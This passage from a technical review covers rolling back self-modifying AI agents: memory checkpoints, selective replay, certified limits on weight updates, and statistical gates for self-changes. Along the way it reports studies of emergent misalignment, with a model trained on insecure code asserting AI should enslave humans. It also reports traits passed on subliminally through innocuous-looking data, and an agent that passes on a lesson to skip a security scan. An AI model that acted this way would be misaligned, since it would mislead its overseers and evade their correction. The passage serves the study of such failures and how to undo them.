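The experiment is very small. Every published average is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if the judge gave one score per question. If the judge had scored just one of the restored agent's answers two points lower, the average would have been 5.0 and the share 0.60. The edit alone had also already reached 7, the top of the scale, so the scores cannot show whether memory pushed the agent further. If it did, the full shift was more than five points and less than 0.68 of it survived.

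The judge is another weak point. Two models from one family may agree on what counts as careful for reasons that people would not share. The judge was also given the self-description in force. For the restored agent, that text called for caution, which could have made its answers look bolder by comparison.

Tallam did not test an agent that received the same five messages but kept its original description throughout. All five messages asked for speed, so a careful assistant that remembers its users' wishes would answer them faster even if nobody had edited its description. If an agent with the original description scored about 5.4, the change that remained after the description was restored would be ordinary learning of preferences, which many operators want to keep. A score near 2.0 would mean that the edit had affected what the agent stored, and that its memories were preserving a change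 the operator had tried to withdraw.

The control combines the original description with an empty memory, which is the state a full reset of this agent would produce. A full reset would therefore have returned trait strength to 2.0, apart from chance variation between answers. Tallam's result is evidence that partial rollback can fail, but it gives no reason to doubt complete rollback.

In April 2026 Tallam ran a second test, without a judge, on GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It used ten questions, with three runs of each, and measured how far the meaning of each answer was from the control's answer to the same question. The restored agents' average distance was 78% of the edited agents' for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These distances are consistent with the first test's result but can't confirm it, because the memories were 50 short technical questions and answers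 written in advance. The restored agent received the original description and this fixed text, neither of which the edit had influenced.

The added text alone could explain the distance, since short entries encourage short answers. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control and 575 in the restored version. Tallam acknowledges that this test cannot separate the lasting effect of memory from a general reaction to extra text. He has planned a study of 2,700 answers that includes a version with neutral filler of the same length.

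### Exchanging memories between agents

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that memory can compete with an agent's instructions. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, they let 50 agents with fixed personas talk to one another in a simulated social network and write their own memories. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, saved checkpoints, and swapped memories or personas between it and ordinary agents. Across twenty pairs, an ordinary agent that kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memories moved about 60% of the way towards that agent on a set of personality tests. Swapping personas moved agents slightly less.

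An ordinary persona with another agent's memories resembles Tallam's restored agent, and a similar share of the effect survived in both. The memories were an agent's own notes on its experiences, so requests from users don't explain the effect. But all twenty pairs used the same authoritarian agent, simulated world and model, and Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that a different persona might outweigh its memories.

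Restoring an agent's instructions can be enough to restore its behaviour when its history agrees with them. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated Paul, an always-on agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that began to speak of Paul as someone else. The software had supplied Paul's persona at the start of each session but left it out whenever a session resumed. Fraile Navarro reproduced some form of the fault in 37 of 40 sessions, and putting the persona back repaired all ten sessions in which he tried it. Paul's conversation history still supported the persona, whereas the memories in Tallam's experiment conflicted with the restored description. Fraile Navarro also tested only which identity the agent spoke as, which may be easier to restore than habits of judgement.

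### Five layers and the pace of review

Tallam explains the failed restoration by dividing an agent into five layers: pretraining, which gives a model its basic knowledge; later training that shapes its conduct; its self-description; its memory; and any changes to its weights while in use. A change in one layer spreads to others. For example, an agent that describes itself as decisive notices different things, stores different memories, and may later train on them. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a lesson stored at a deeper level of a coding agent can influence more decisions and becomes harder to trace or reverse.

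To compare the layers, Tallam gives each a score for how hard it is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily an operator can reverse a change, and o is how easily a person can observe a change. All four range from 0 to 1.

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
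| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam's inputs are illustrative, not measured, and the ranking depends on them. If better tools raised the observability of weight changes from 0.15 to 0.30, the score for weight changes would fall to 0.51, below that of memory. The formula is useful mainly because it separates how often something changes from how hard it is to govern. A self-description may change constantly and still be easy to govern, since its r and o are both close to 1.

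Tallam concludes that review must keep pace with the deepest layer that is changing. Taken literally, this is poor advice for an agent whose memory changes daily and whose weights change monthly, because it would allow a month between reviews. Tallam avoids this problem in a more detailed recommendation, which calls for review as often as memory changes when memory is changing, and for checkpoints and outside tests when weights are changing.

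The argument for rolling back quickly is that a fault becomes harder to undo as its effects spread, which Tallam calls the ratchet problem. The experiment does not test this, because it restored the description at only one point. A test would restore the description after five, fifty and five hundred exchanges and check whether a larger share of the change in behaviour remained after later restorations.

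### What a complete checkpoint contains

A full rollback needs a copy of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, saved at the same moment.

| Part of the checkpoint | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, including small add-on files trained later | A trained lesson survives the restoration of every text file |
| Memory store, with its summaries and derived lessons | A summary repeats the entry that the operator removed |
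| Search indexes and caches | The agent finds deleted text, or can't find restored text |
| Standing instructions, skills and tools | Old memories operate under rules that did not exist when the agent wrote them |
| History of open conversations | A running session continues to use the faulty lesson |
| Software settings and versions of outside dependencies | The files are correct but the agent never receives them, or interprets them differently |

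Memory is harder to save than it looks because systems copy it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a single memory can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, reflected lessons, shared stores and audit records. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents a system that returns an agent's whole memory to an earlier state, whereas commercial tools reverse one entry at a time.

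Paul's case shows why a checkpoint should include settings. His persona file stayed intact, but the instructions that reached the model shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the next. Outside dependencies are harder to save. Many agents search their memories with a separate model that converts text into lists of numbers. If its supplier changes that model, new searches no longer match the numbers in an old index. An operator who rents the main model can't save its weights and has to rely on the supplier to keep the old version available.

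Some records should stay as they are during a rollback. If a user asked the operator to delete an address last week, restoring last month's memory store brings the address back, so the operator has to repeat every deletion made since that copy was saved. The same goes for withdrawn permissions and security repairs. The log of what went wrong should also survive, or nobody can trace the fault.

The operator then has to test the restored agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends testing behaviour within the agent's normal working cycle after a rollback. Casual conversation is a poor test. After the fault, some sessions returned to normal conversation when users contradicted Paul. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these apparently recovered agents who was speaking, and only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their persona.

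*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### What no rollback reaches

Restoring an agent does not reverse what it has done. The survey distinguishes between undoing a stored fact, a half-finished task, and an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. An operator may be able to compensate for a payment by asking for a refund, but cannot change the fact that a customer acted on bad advice. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that rolling back a robot's software does not repair an object the robot has broken.

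Restoring one agent also leaves copies of its memories in other agents. Suppose an agent learns that it can skip a security scan and tells a second agent, which writes this down. The operator restores the first agent, the second repeats the advice, and the first learns it again. To prevent this, the operator needs a record of every agent that read the lesson and the authority to correct them all. It won't have that authority if some of them belong to another company. Approval before an update takes effect is therefore most useful for agents that can spend money, delete data or write to a shared store.

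### How much learning a rollback costs

A complete rollback removes good lessons along with the bad one. Suppose an operator saves checkpoints C days apart and finds a fault D days after it entered. The newest clean checkpoint was saved up to C days before the fault entered, so the rollback loses between D and D + C days of learning. If the fault is equally likely to enter at any time between checkpoints, the average loss is D + C/2 days.

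| Fault found after | Checkpoint every | Learning lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | 10 to 17 days | 13.5 days |
| 10 days | 1 day | 10 to 11 days | 10.5 days |
| 5 days | 7 days | 5 to 12 days | 8.5 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 30 to 37 days | 33.5 days |

Finding a fault a day sooner preserves a full day of learning, while taking checkpoints a day closer together preserves half a day on average. The operator must also keep checkpoints long enough to still have one from before the fault. With weekly checkpoints kept for 30 days, that is certain only if the operator finds the fault within 23 days of its start.

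These calculations assume that the operator knows when the fault appeared. If it doesn't, it has to test old checkpoints for the fault. OpenAI could not do this for sycophancy when it rolled back GPT-4o, and the earlier version it restored was also sycophantic. If the fault persisted once it appeared, the operator can repeatedly test the middle checkpoint and rule out half of those remaining, so four tests are enough to find the first faulty checkpoint among 16.

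With batching, if a system takes one approved update every 14 days and the operator notices a fault ten days after a release, restoring the previous version removes that one update, which holds 14 days of experience. The system hasn't yet learned from the ten days since the release, but the operator should check that experience before using it, because the faulty version helped to produce it.

### Undoing only the fault

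An operator that kept a record of the agent's experience can restore a clean checkpoint and replay what followed without the faulty item. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, worked out the minimum cost for an agent's working state, which includes its conversation, summaries and plans. If the fault entered at step τ of T, every state before τ is clean and every later one may depend on the fault, so an exact repair has to recompute

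T − τ + 1

steps in the worst case. In a session of 100 steps, a fault that entered at step 90 requires 11 steps of replay, and one that entered at step 10 requires 91.

Their experiments, on three models with seven or eight billion weights, also show that deleting the original memory achieves little. In one test, the agent chose between two similar providers, and an earlier preference, since withdrawn, had ruled one of them out. After the researchers deleted the stored preference, the agent still avoided that provider every time, without mentioning why. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time, and so did the agent after selective replay. Replay processed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for starting from scratch, though ordinary caching would cut that to 202.

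Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, try to save more by redoing only the necessary steps. Their system logs which memories supported each conclusion and action. Starting from a faulty memory, it follows these links forward, keeps any conclusion that has separate support, and recomputes the rest only where the final answer depends on it. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They counted a case as recovered if the agent then answered correctly, and they asked the agent again later using the repaired memory store. Multiplying the two success rates gives the share of cases that stayed repaired.

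| Method | Recovered at first | Recovered cases that failed again | Stayed repaired | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Selective repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Remove faulty memories and replay all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Selective repair did best on the first answer and kept every sound memory, but repairs made by the judging model lasted slightly more often. Outdated memories caused most of the difference, since 78.1% of the recovered cases involving them failed again. Replaying everything gave the most lasting repairs but used about four times the resources of selective repair. Erasing all memory did worst because many correct answers depended on the sound memories it destroyed.

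Selective repair recovered 68% of 50 further cases adapted from another benchmark, and only 5.9% of the recovered cases failed again, so the relapse rate varies a good deal with the kind of fault. The 50 cases contained only deliberately corrupted memories, not outdated ones.

Both methods need detailed logs from before the fault, and in both sets of experiments the researchers told the system which item was faulty. An operator would have to identify that item first. Neither method applies to weights, for which the exact remedy is to retrain from an earlier checkpoint without the faulty data. For memory, an operator could use selective repair to get the agent working again, then replay the full record from a clean checkpoint and test the result before it replaces the repaired version.

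## Certified limits on how far an update may move a model's weights

An update cap applies before release, whereas a rollback repairs a model after a faulty update has reached users. Most caps limit only how far the weights move, and the operator has to trust that a small change in weights means a small change in behaviour. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute limits that come with a proof about the model's behaviour, though so far only for small networks and for small classifiers on top of larger ones.

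### A region in which every version meets the requirement

A model with p weights is a point in a space with p dimensions, and an update moves it to another point. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of that space that contains the model's present weights and in which every point provably meets a stated requirement:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures how badly the model with weights θ′ does on an input x whose correct answer is y. E is the average over the kind of input the requirement covers, and δ is the highest average of φ the operator will accept. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.1 means every version in the region is at least 90% accurate on those inputs.

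The updated model meets the requirement as long as its weights end up inside the region, whatever the training method and even if an attacker supplies the training data. Unlike a test of one candidate, the certificate covers every candidate within the region.

A region that contains only the current weights satisfies the definition but permits no learning, so the researchers look for the largest region they can certify.

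### Computing the region and keeping training inside it

Nobody can search efficiently over regions of every shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the model on its first task and choose the requirement.
2. For each test example, calculate the worst output that any weights in the box could produce. Interval bound propagation does this by carrying a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. For a classifier, the worst case combines the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for every other answer.
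3. Widen the box as far as the requirement allows, by maximising size(T) + λ(δ − worst-case error). The search raises λ while the box breaks the requirement, which makes further violations more costly.
4. Certify the finished box. The search needs a smooth stand-in for accuracy, but the certificate uses accuracy itself.
5. Train on new data. Whenever a step takes a weight past one of its limits, set it back to that limit, an operation called projection.

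For example, a model with two weights, a and b, reads a number x and gives the right answer a score of ax and the wrong one a score of bx. With a = 1.0, b = 0.4 and x = 2, the scores are 2.0 and 0.8. If each weight may move by up to 0.25, the worst case is a = 0.75 and b = 0.65, which gives scores of 1.5 and 1.3, so the model answers this input correctly for all weights in the allowed box. An update to a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 would reverse the answer, but projection moves it back to the worst case in the box, where the answer is still correct. Projection also alters an update to a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, which would have been harmless (2.2 against 1.8), because a box limits each weight separately and can't allow b to rise further when a also rises.

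Projecting once, at the end of training, is enough for the guarantee, but Liu and colleagues found that it may not fix an update that has gone wrong outside the limits. In their main experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues project during training, so the model learns within the limits from the start.

The certificate also has to allow for the luck of the test sample. With N test examples and an error measure between 0 and 1, the worst-case error on the sample must be at most

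δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

for the true error to stay below δ with probability 1 − β. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 for 10,000. The calculation assumes that the examples had no part in shaping the box, so an operator needs separate data for the search and the certificate.

### What the constrained models could still learn

In the first experiments, a small image-recognition network learned handwritten digits two at a time. In the hardest version, it had to choose among all the digits so far without being told which pair an image came from. The constrained network's average accuracy was competitive with that of established methods against catastrophic forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation, and its accuracy had a guaranteed minimum. InterContiNet, an earlier method based on boxes, tended to lose nearly all its room to learn.

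In a second test, on photographs of animals and vehicles, only the classifier at the end of a larger network kept learning. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles, the constrained classifier was more accurate than the alternatives, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than what the alternatives achieved without a guarantee.

The loss in ability to learn was clearest in a separate set of 15 runs on the digits. With the largest box the search could find, the network reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four digits it had seen. The search had given most of the allowed movement to weights that hardly affect the output and left the useful ones almost fixed. The researchers found that the best boxes appeared early in the search, so they now save boxes along the way and choose among them.

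They gained more by using a small sample of data from the next task to identify the weights the task would need. Freezing the other 82.5% left these weights much more room to move, because a frozen weight adds nothing to the worst case. Accuracy on the second pair rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs. Without the sample, the best result from freezing weights was 39%.

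An operator seldom has data from future tasks, but when a batch closes, the operator has all the experience that the next candidate will learn from. Part of that experience can serve as a substitute for future data in choosing which weights to leave free to move. The certificate is still valid, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the operator chose the box.

Training with this method on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. Finding the box took 13 seconds, slightly less than half of the extra time over ordinary training.

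### Why the method has not reached whole language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tried their method on text. They used language models from five companies to turn comments into lists of numbers, trained a single layer to recognise hate speech from them, and certified a box for that layer. After updates on five other hate-speech datasets, the layer sometimes did slightly worse on the new data than it would have with unconstrained training, but it still had a useful guaranteed minimum performance on the original data. A similar test on the sentiment of reviews in several languages gave results comparable to elastic weight consolidation. The language models never changed, so the guarantee covers only the added layer, which has a few thousand weights.

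The obstacle is that the calculated limits widen with every layer. Write A for the centre of a layer's weights and R for how far they may move either way, and z and s for the same two quantities of the layer's input. The output then has centre Az and may vary either way by

R|z| + |A|s + Rs

The first term comes from this layer's weights, the second from uncertainty that earlier layers passed on, and the third from both together. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, where every weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the input is 1, the true output lies between 0.35 and 2.59, but the formula gives −0.59 to 2.59. In a wide network with dozens of layers, the calculated worst case is so bad that only a tiny box passes. The researchers expect the early layers of deep networks to end up effectively frozen. Their method also assumes activation functions (the simple curves applied between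 layers) that never fall as their input rises. Many current language models do not meet this condition exactly, though the researchers think it can be relaxed.

A more basic limit is that the certificate covers only the stated property. To certify one of the model's values, an operator has to express it as a score that software can bound for each input, such as the probability that the model's reply to a harmful request begins with a refusal. A model whose weights stay inside the certified box could still open with a refusal and then comply, or start flattering its users.

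### Limits on weight distance and on changes in output

Developers can apply simpler limits to models of any size. A norm cap restricts the total distance between the candidate's weights θ and the reference version's weights:

‖θ − θ_ref‖₂ = √Σ(θᵢ − θ_ref,ᵢ)² ≤ c

If a candidate exceeds the cap, the developer can shrink the whole change until it fits. The formula limits only the size of the change, not its effects. Moving each of seven billion weights by 0.0001 and moving 7,000 of them by 0.1 give the same distance, about 8.4, though the effects may be very different. Distance also depends on how the weights store what the network has learned. Bakman and colleagues' matrix trick shows that a developer can rewrite two layers so that the weights move a long way while every answer stays the same.

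A divergence cap compares outputs instead. For a given prompt, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old model's probabilities p and the new model's probabilities q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(answer) · ln(p(answer) / q(answer))

The KL divergence D between the original and updated models' answers to a prompt is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. No answer's probability on that prompt can change by more than √(D/2), so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 10 percentage points. Divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply, so 0.0002 per token over 500 tokens allows the probability of a whole reply to change by up to 22 percentage points.

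Developers usually average the divergence over many prompts, which can hide a severe change on a few. If the probability of refusing falls from 99% to 1% on one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average divergence is 0.0045. Shifting a fifty-fifty choice to about 55% on every prompt gives the same average. The cap also does not cover kinds of prompt that the developer did not measure.

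| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Norm cap | Total distance that the weights move | Any change in behaviour that a move of that size can cause |
| Divergence cap | Average change in answers to the measured prompts | Other prompts, and large changes on a few prompts |
| Locally invariant domain | The stated property, on the kind of input tested | Every property the operator did not state |

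Many developers use a penalty instead of a cap, adding λ‖θ − θ_ref‖² or λD to the quantity that training minimises. A penalty sets no maximum, so training can still move the model a long way if the gain is large enough.

### A hundred small updates

A cap measured from the previous version lets small steps add up, so a hundred updates of at most ε each can take the model 100ε from the reference version:

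‖θ₁₀₀ − θ_ref‖ ≤ ε + ε + … + ε = 100ε

The model moves the full 100ε only if every update points in the same direction. If the directions are unrelated, the distance is closer to √100 × ε = 10ε. A consistent pressure, such as users who always prefer agreement, therefore moves the model much further than random variation does.

Divergence accumulates faster, because for small changes it grows with the square of the shift. If a model agrees with a false claim 50% of the time and each update adds 0.1 percentage points, each version has a divergence of about 0.000002 from the one before. After a hundred updates, the model agrees 60% of the time and its divergence from the reference version is 0.02, which is 10,000 times as large. A divergence cap that compares neighbouring versions would need to be extremely tight to limit drift.

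Measuring from the reference version closes this gap, much as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposed drift limit would. But with a total cap of 20ε, a model that keeps learning in one direction must stop after 20 updates until a full review approves a new reference version. Useful learning tends to move the weights in a consistent direction, so it reaches the cap sooner than random variation does.

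The operator can let the model keep learning during reviews, but the length of a review then determines how large the cap must be. Suppose updates arrive daily, each moves the weights by at most ε, and a full review takes 14 days. Reviewers examine a snapshot while the live model keeps learning, so by the time the snapshot becomes the new reference version, the live model may be 14ε away from it. By the end of the next review, the distance may be 28ε. A cap below 28ε will therefore sometimes halt learning, even if reviews run back to back. In general, uninterrupted learning requires a cap of at least twice the distance the model can move during one review, so a faster review permits a tighter cap.

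Locally invariant domains have the cumulative limit built in. After each task, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a new box and keep only the part that overlaps with the earlier ones. The weights never leave the first box, so the first guarantee holds however many updates follow. However, the room for learning can only shrink, and the algorithm stops if no overlap remains.

A second version of the algorithm keeps some examples from earlier tasks. When the model can't reach a target accuracy on a new task, the algorithm draws 200 stored examples from each earlier task and computes a new box around the current weights. This gives the model room to learn again without a full review, because the algorithm rechecks the old requirements. However, the algorithm no longer limits how far the weights can move from the original model. The certificates also become weaker, because 200 examples require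 a margin of 8.7 points at 95% confidence. Each new certificate adds another chance of error, so a long series needs a limit on the total chance of error.

### Narrow training that changes values broadly

Norm and divergence caps rely on the assumption that a small change in weights or outputs means a small change in values. The strongest evidence against this assumption is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.

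Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, asserting for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. In GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The effect did not appear when the training used secure code, or the same insecure code in response to users who had explicitly asked for it. The team suspects that the model learns more from the intent behind the answers than from their content.

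Later work has found the effect with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts from outside the training subject. Ordinary data can cause a milder form. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers that people posted on a public question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some.

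Whether a norm cap would prevent this depends on how far the weights have to move. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model needs a smaller weight change to become generally misaligned than to learn bad behaviour in one subject alone. If so, a norm cap set between the two distances would rule out the narrow change and permit the broad one. A cap below both would prevent both changes, but it might also block most of what the operator wants the model to learn.

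Limits on output did better in Kaczér and colleagues' own tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on harmful answers in four subjects and asked it general questions. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from the original's answers on the training data, removed about nine-tenths of the misalignment. Two other methods removed slightly more on average. One removed 94% by mixing in 5% safety examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much less accurately than an aligned model did. The other removed 97% by adding an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that its weights shifted away from that trait to compensate.

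| Subject of harmful training | Misaligned answers, no protection | With KL penalty | With chosen safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Each figure comes from a single run judged by a language model. Penalizing the distance between the two models' internal activity instead had almost no effect, so what the penalty measures matters a great deal.

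The KL penalty can also block learning. The researchers invented algebra exercises in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings. On the three harder levels, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with the KL penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The original model gave the correct answers very low probability, so the penalty worked directly against learning them. The penalty did no harm (45% correct, against 42% without it) on questions in Faroese, a language in which the original model had little ability. The harm therefore depends on how sharply the training contradicts what the model already does, and the penalty would most hinder corrections to confident mistakes.

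### Gradual and abrupt changes during training

A cap is easier to set if behaviour worsens gradually as the weights move further. If it changes abruptly at some threshold, a model may pass every test at one distance and fail badly at a slightly greater one.

Most evidence from larger models points to gradual change. Betley and colleagues tested checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten training steps. Models trained on secure and insecure code diverged after about 40 steps, and the insecure ones then grew steadily more likely to give misaligned answers. The coding results had begun to diverge earlier and kept improving, so the team doubts that stopping early would keep the skill and avoid the misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose by about the same amount each time the model's error on the training data halved. They also varied the learning schedule, but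 this did not meaningfully reduce misalignment in runs that learned the task equally well.

Some earlier work reported a sharp transition. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for it by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the misalignment but found no consistent jump in the weights that matched the change in behaviour. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to correct the model and make it resist further training on risky advice. Most of this effect disappeared when they made the safe answers as short as the risky ones, so it was partly due to length. Their result weakens the case for abrupt change, and for the idea that an operator could detect a change in values by watching how the weights move.

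The clearest claim of a threshold comes from GPT-2, a small, old model. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports that GPT-2 became sycophantic about 94% of the time after training on around 250 number sequences written by a sycophantic model. But the study tested no amounts between 100 and 250 sequences, and it used a simple text-similarity model for scoring. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) found a sharp threshold in Llama-2 and a smooth rise in Qwen2.5 under the same conditions. An operator who has measured how one model responds to updates can't assume that another will respond the same way.

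### Traits in harmless-looking data

Vir and Bhatnagar's number sequences are an example of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that appear unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" copy of the original model on the remaining replies. The student then often names the cat as its favourite animal.

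Nief and colleagues considered this a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each layer. They found that the trait was passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, attribute the middle peak to a flaw in that experiment, because each rank needs its own learning rate. When they tuned the rate for each rank, tighter restrictions produced a stronger trait. With 25,800 number sequences, a student that could change every weight named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 add-on. Penalising the size of the weight change had a similar effect. A rank-256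 add-on trained on 10,000 sequences barely acquired the trait without a penalty, but with one it acquired the trait about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 add-on, or more strongly. In a related experiment, a stronger KL penalty also increased the transfer of a hidden preference.

The likely reason, which the researchers offer as a hypothesis, is that a restricted student can't memorise thousands of separate number lists, so it learns whatever simple tendency explains them all, in this case the teacher's preference for cats. They report each set-up at the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly, so their figures don't show how strong the effect usually is. A cap of zero would prevent transfer, so the effect must eventually fall as the cap tightens. But replacing a loose cap with a moderate one could make a hidden trait stronger.

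This conflicts with Kaczér and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty suppresses misalignment. This may be because their training data contained openly harmful answers, which the original model would rarely give, so the penalty directly discouraged them. The original model could plausibly have given each answer in the number lists, so a penalty measured on those lists does little to prevent a change that appears when someone asks about animals. If that is right, an operator should measure divergence on a broad set of prompts about conduct as well as on the training data.

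The effect does not always depend on LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA when researchers give the teacher its bias by altering its internal activity instead of prompting it. Tests can also miss a trait that has transferred. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with standing instructions that identified the model as ChatGPT. Tested under the same instructions, the best of these students named the wolf 98% of the time. Under instructions that identified it as Qwen, the rate was below 1%, lower than the original model's 9%. A gate should therefore test a candidate under the standing instructions it will have in service, as well as under others.

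Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student come from the same original model, as successive versions of a deployed system normally do. After a rollback, an operator may want to train the restored version on work the faulty version did before anyone noticed the fault. The experiments suggest that some of the fault could return this way, even if reviewers have removed every visibly bad answer. None of these studies tested this case, but excluding the faulty version's outputs from later training would avoid the risk.

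## Statistical tests that decide whether an agent may keep its own changes

An update cap limits how far a candidate may move from an earlier version but doesn't show whether the candidate works better. It is also hard to apply to an agent that learns by rewriting its own instructions, because one changed sentence can affect everything the agent does. Several research groups therefore measure behaviour directly. The agent proposes a change, a program runs the agent with and without it, and the agent keeps the change only if the results pass a statistical test. Most of this work concerns the harness, the software around a language model that holds its instructions, tools, memory and step limits.

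### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

If two versions attempt different tasks, their scores differ partly because some tasks are harder. The basic gate avoids this by running both on the same tasks. Score each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let X be the candidate's score minus the current version's on one task, so that X is 1, 0 or −1. The average of X over n tasks, written X̄, estimates the candidate's gain. The gate then subtracts a margin for luck:

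L = X̄ − √(2 ln(1/α) / n)

Here α is the risk the operator will accept of adopting a candidate that is no better. The gate adopts the candidate only if L is above zero. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 tasks, the margin is 7.7 percentage points, so a candidate that scored 6 points higher would fail. With 25,000 tasks, the margin falls to 1.5 points.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a more efficient test on an image classifier. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber designed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence. Their test counts only the images on which the two versions disagree, since a candidate that is no better should win at most half of those. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, the first candidate won 3,941 disagreements and lost 954,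 so the team installed it and trained the next candidate from it. The second candidate was 0.43 points better on the images used to select it, but it won 401 disagreements and lost 405 in the test, so the team kept the current version. On a further 12,804 held-out images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better, so the test had blocked only a tiny improvement.

The formula for L holds only if the operator fixes n in advance. An operator who watches the results arrive and stops when they look good will adopt too many candidates. "Anytime-valid" tests remove this problem, and one kind works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction λ of what it has on the candidate in each comparison:

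Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ)

If the candidate is no better, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the sum ever reaches 1/α is at most α, no matter how often anyone checks. At α = 0.05, the gate adopts the candidate once the sum has grown from one unit to 20. With λ = 0.2, this takes 17 wins with no losses.

### Why the errors add up

An agent that keeps learning may face the gate hundreds of times. Suppose it proposes changes that have no effect at all, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one gets through is

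1 − 0.95ᵏ

after k attempts, which is 40% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. Harmful changes pass less often than useless ones, but with enough attempts some of them will pass too.

The usual remedy is an error budget. The operator chooses a total risk δ for the system's whole life and gives attempt k a share α_k, with shares that add up to no more than δ. Each attempt uses up its share, even if it fails. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of ever adopting a change that is no improvement is at most δ. One schedule that Wu and colleagues give is α_k = δ/(k(k+1)), which suits an agent with no planned end because the shares add up to δ over infinitely many attempts.

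### Sengupta's shrinking allowance

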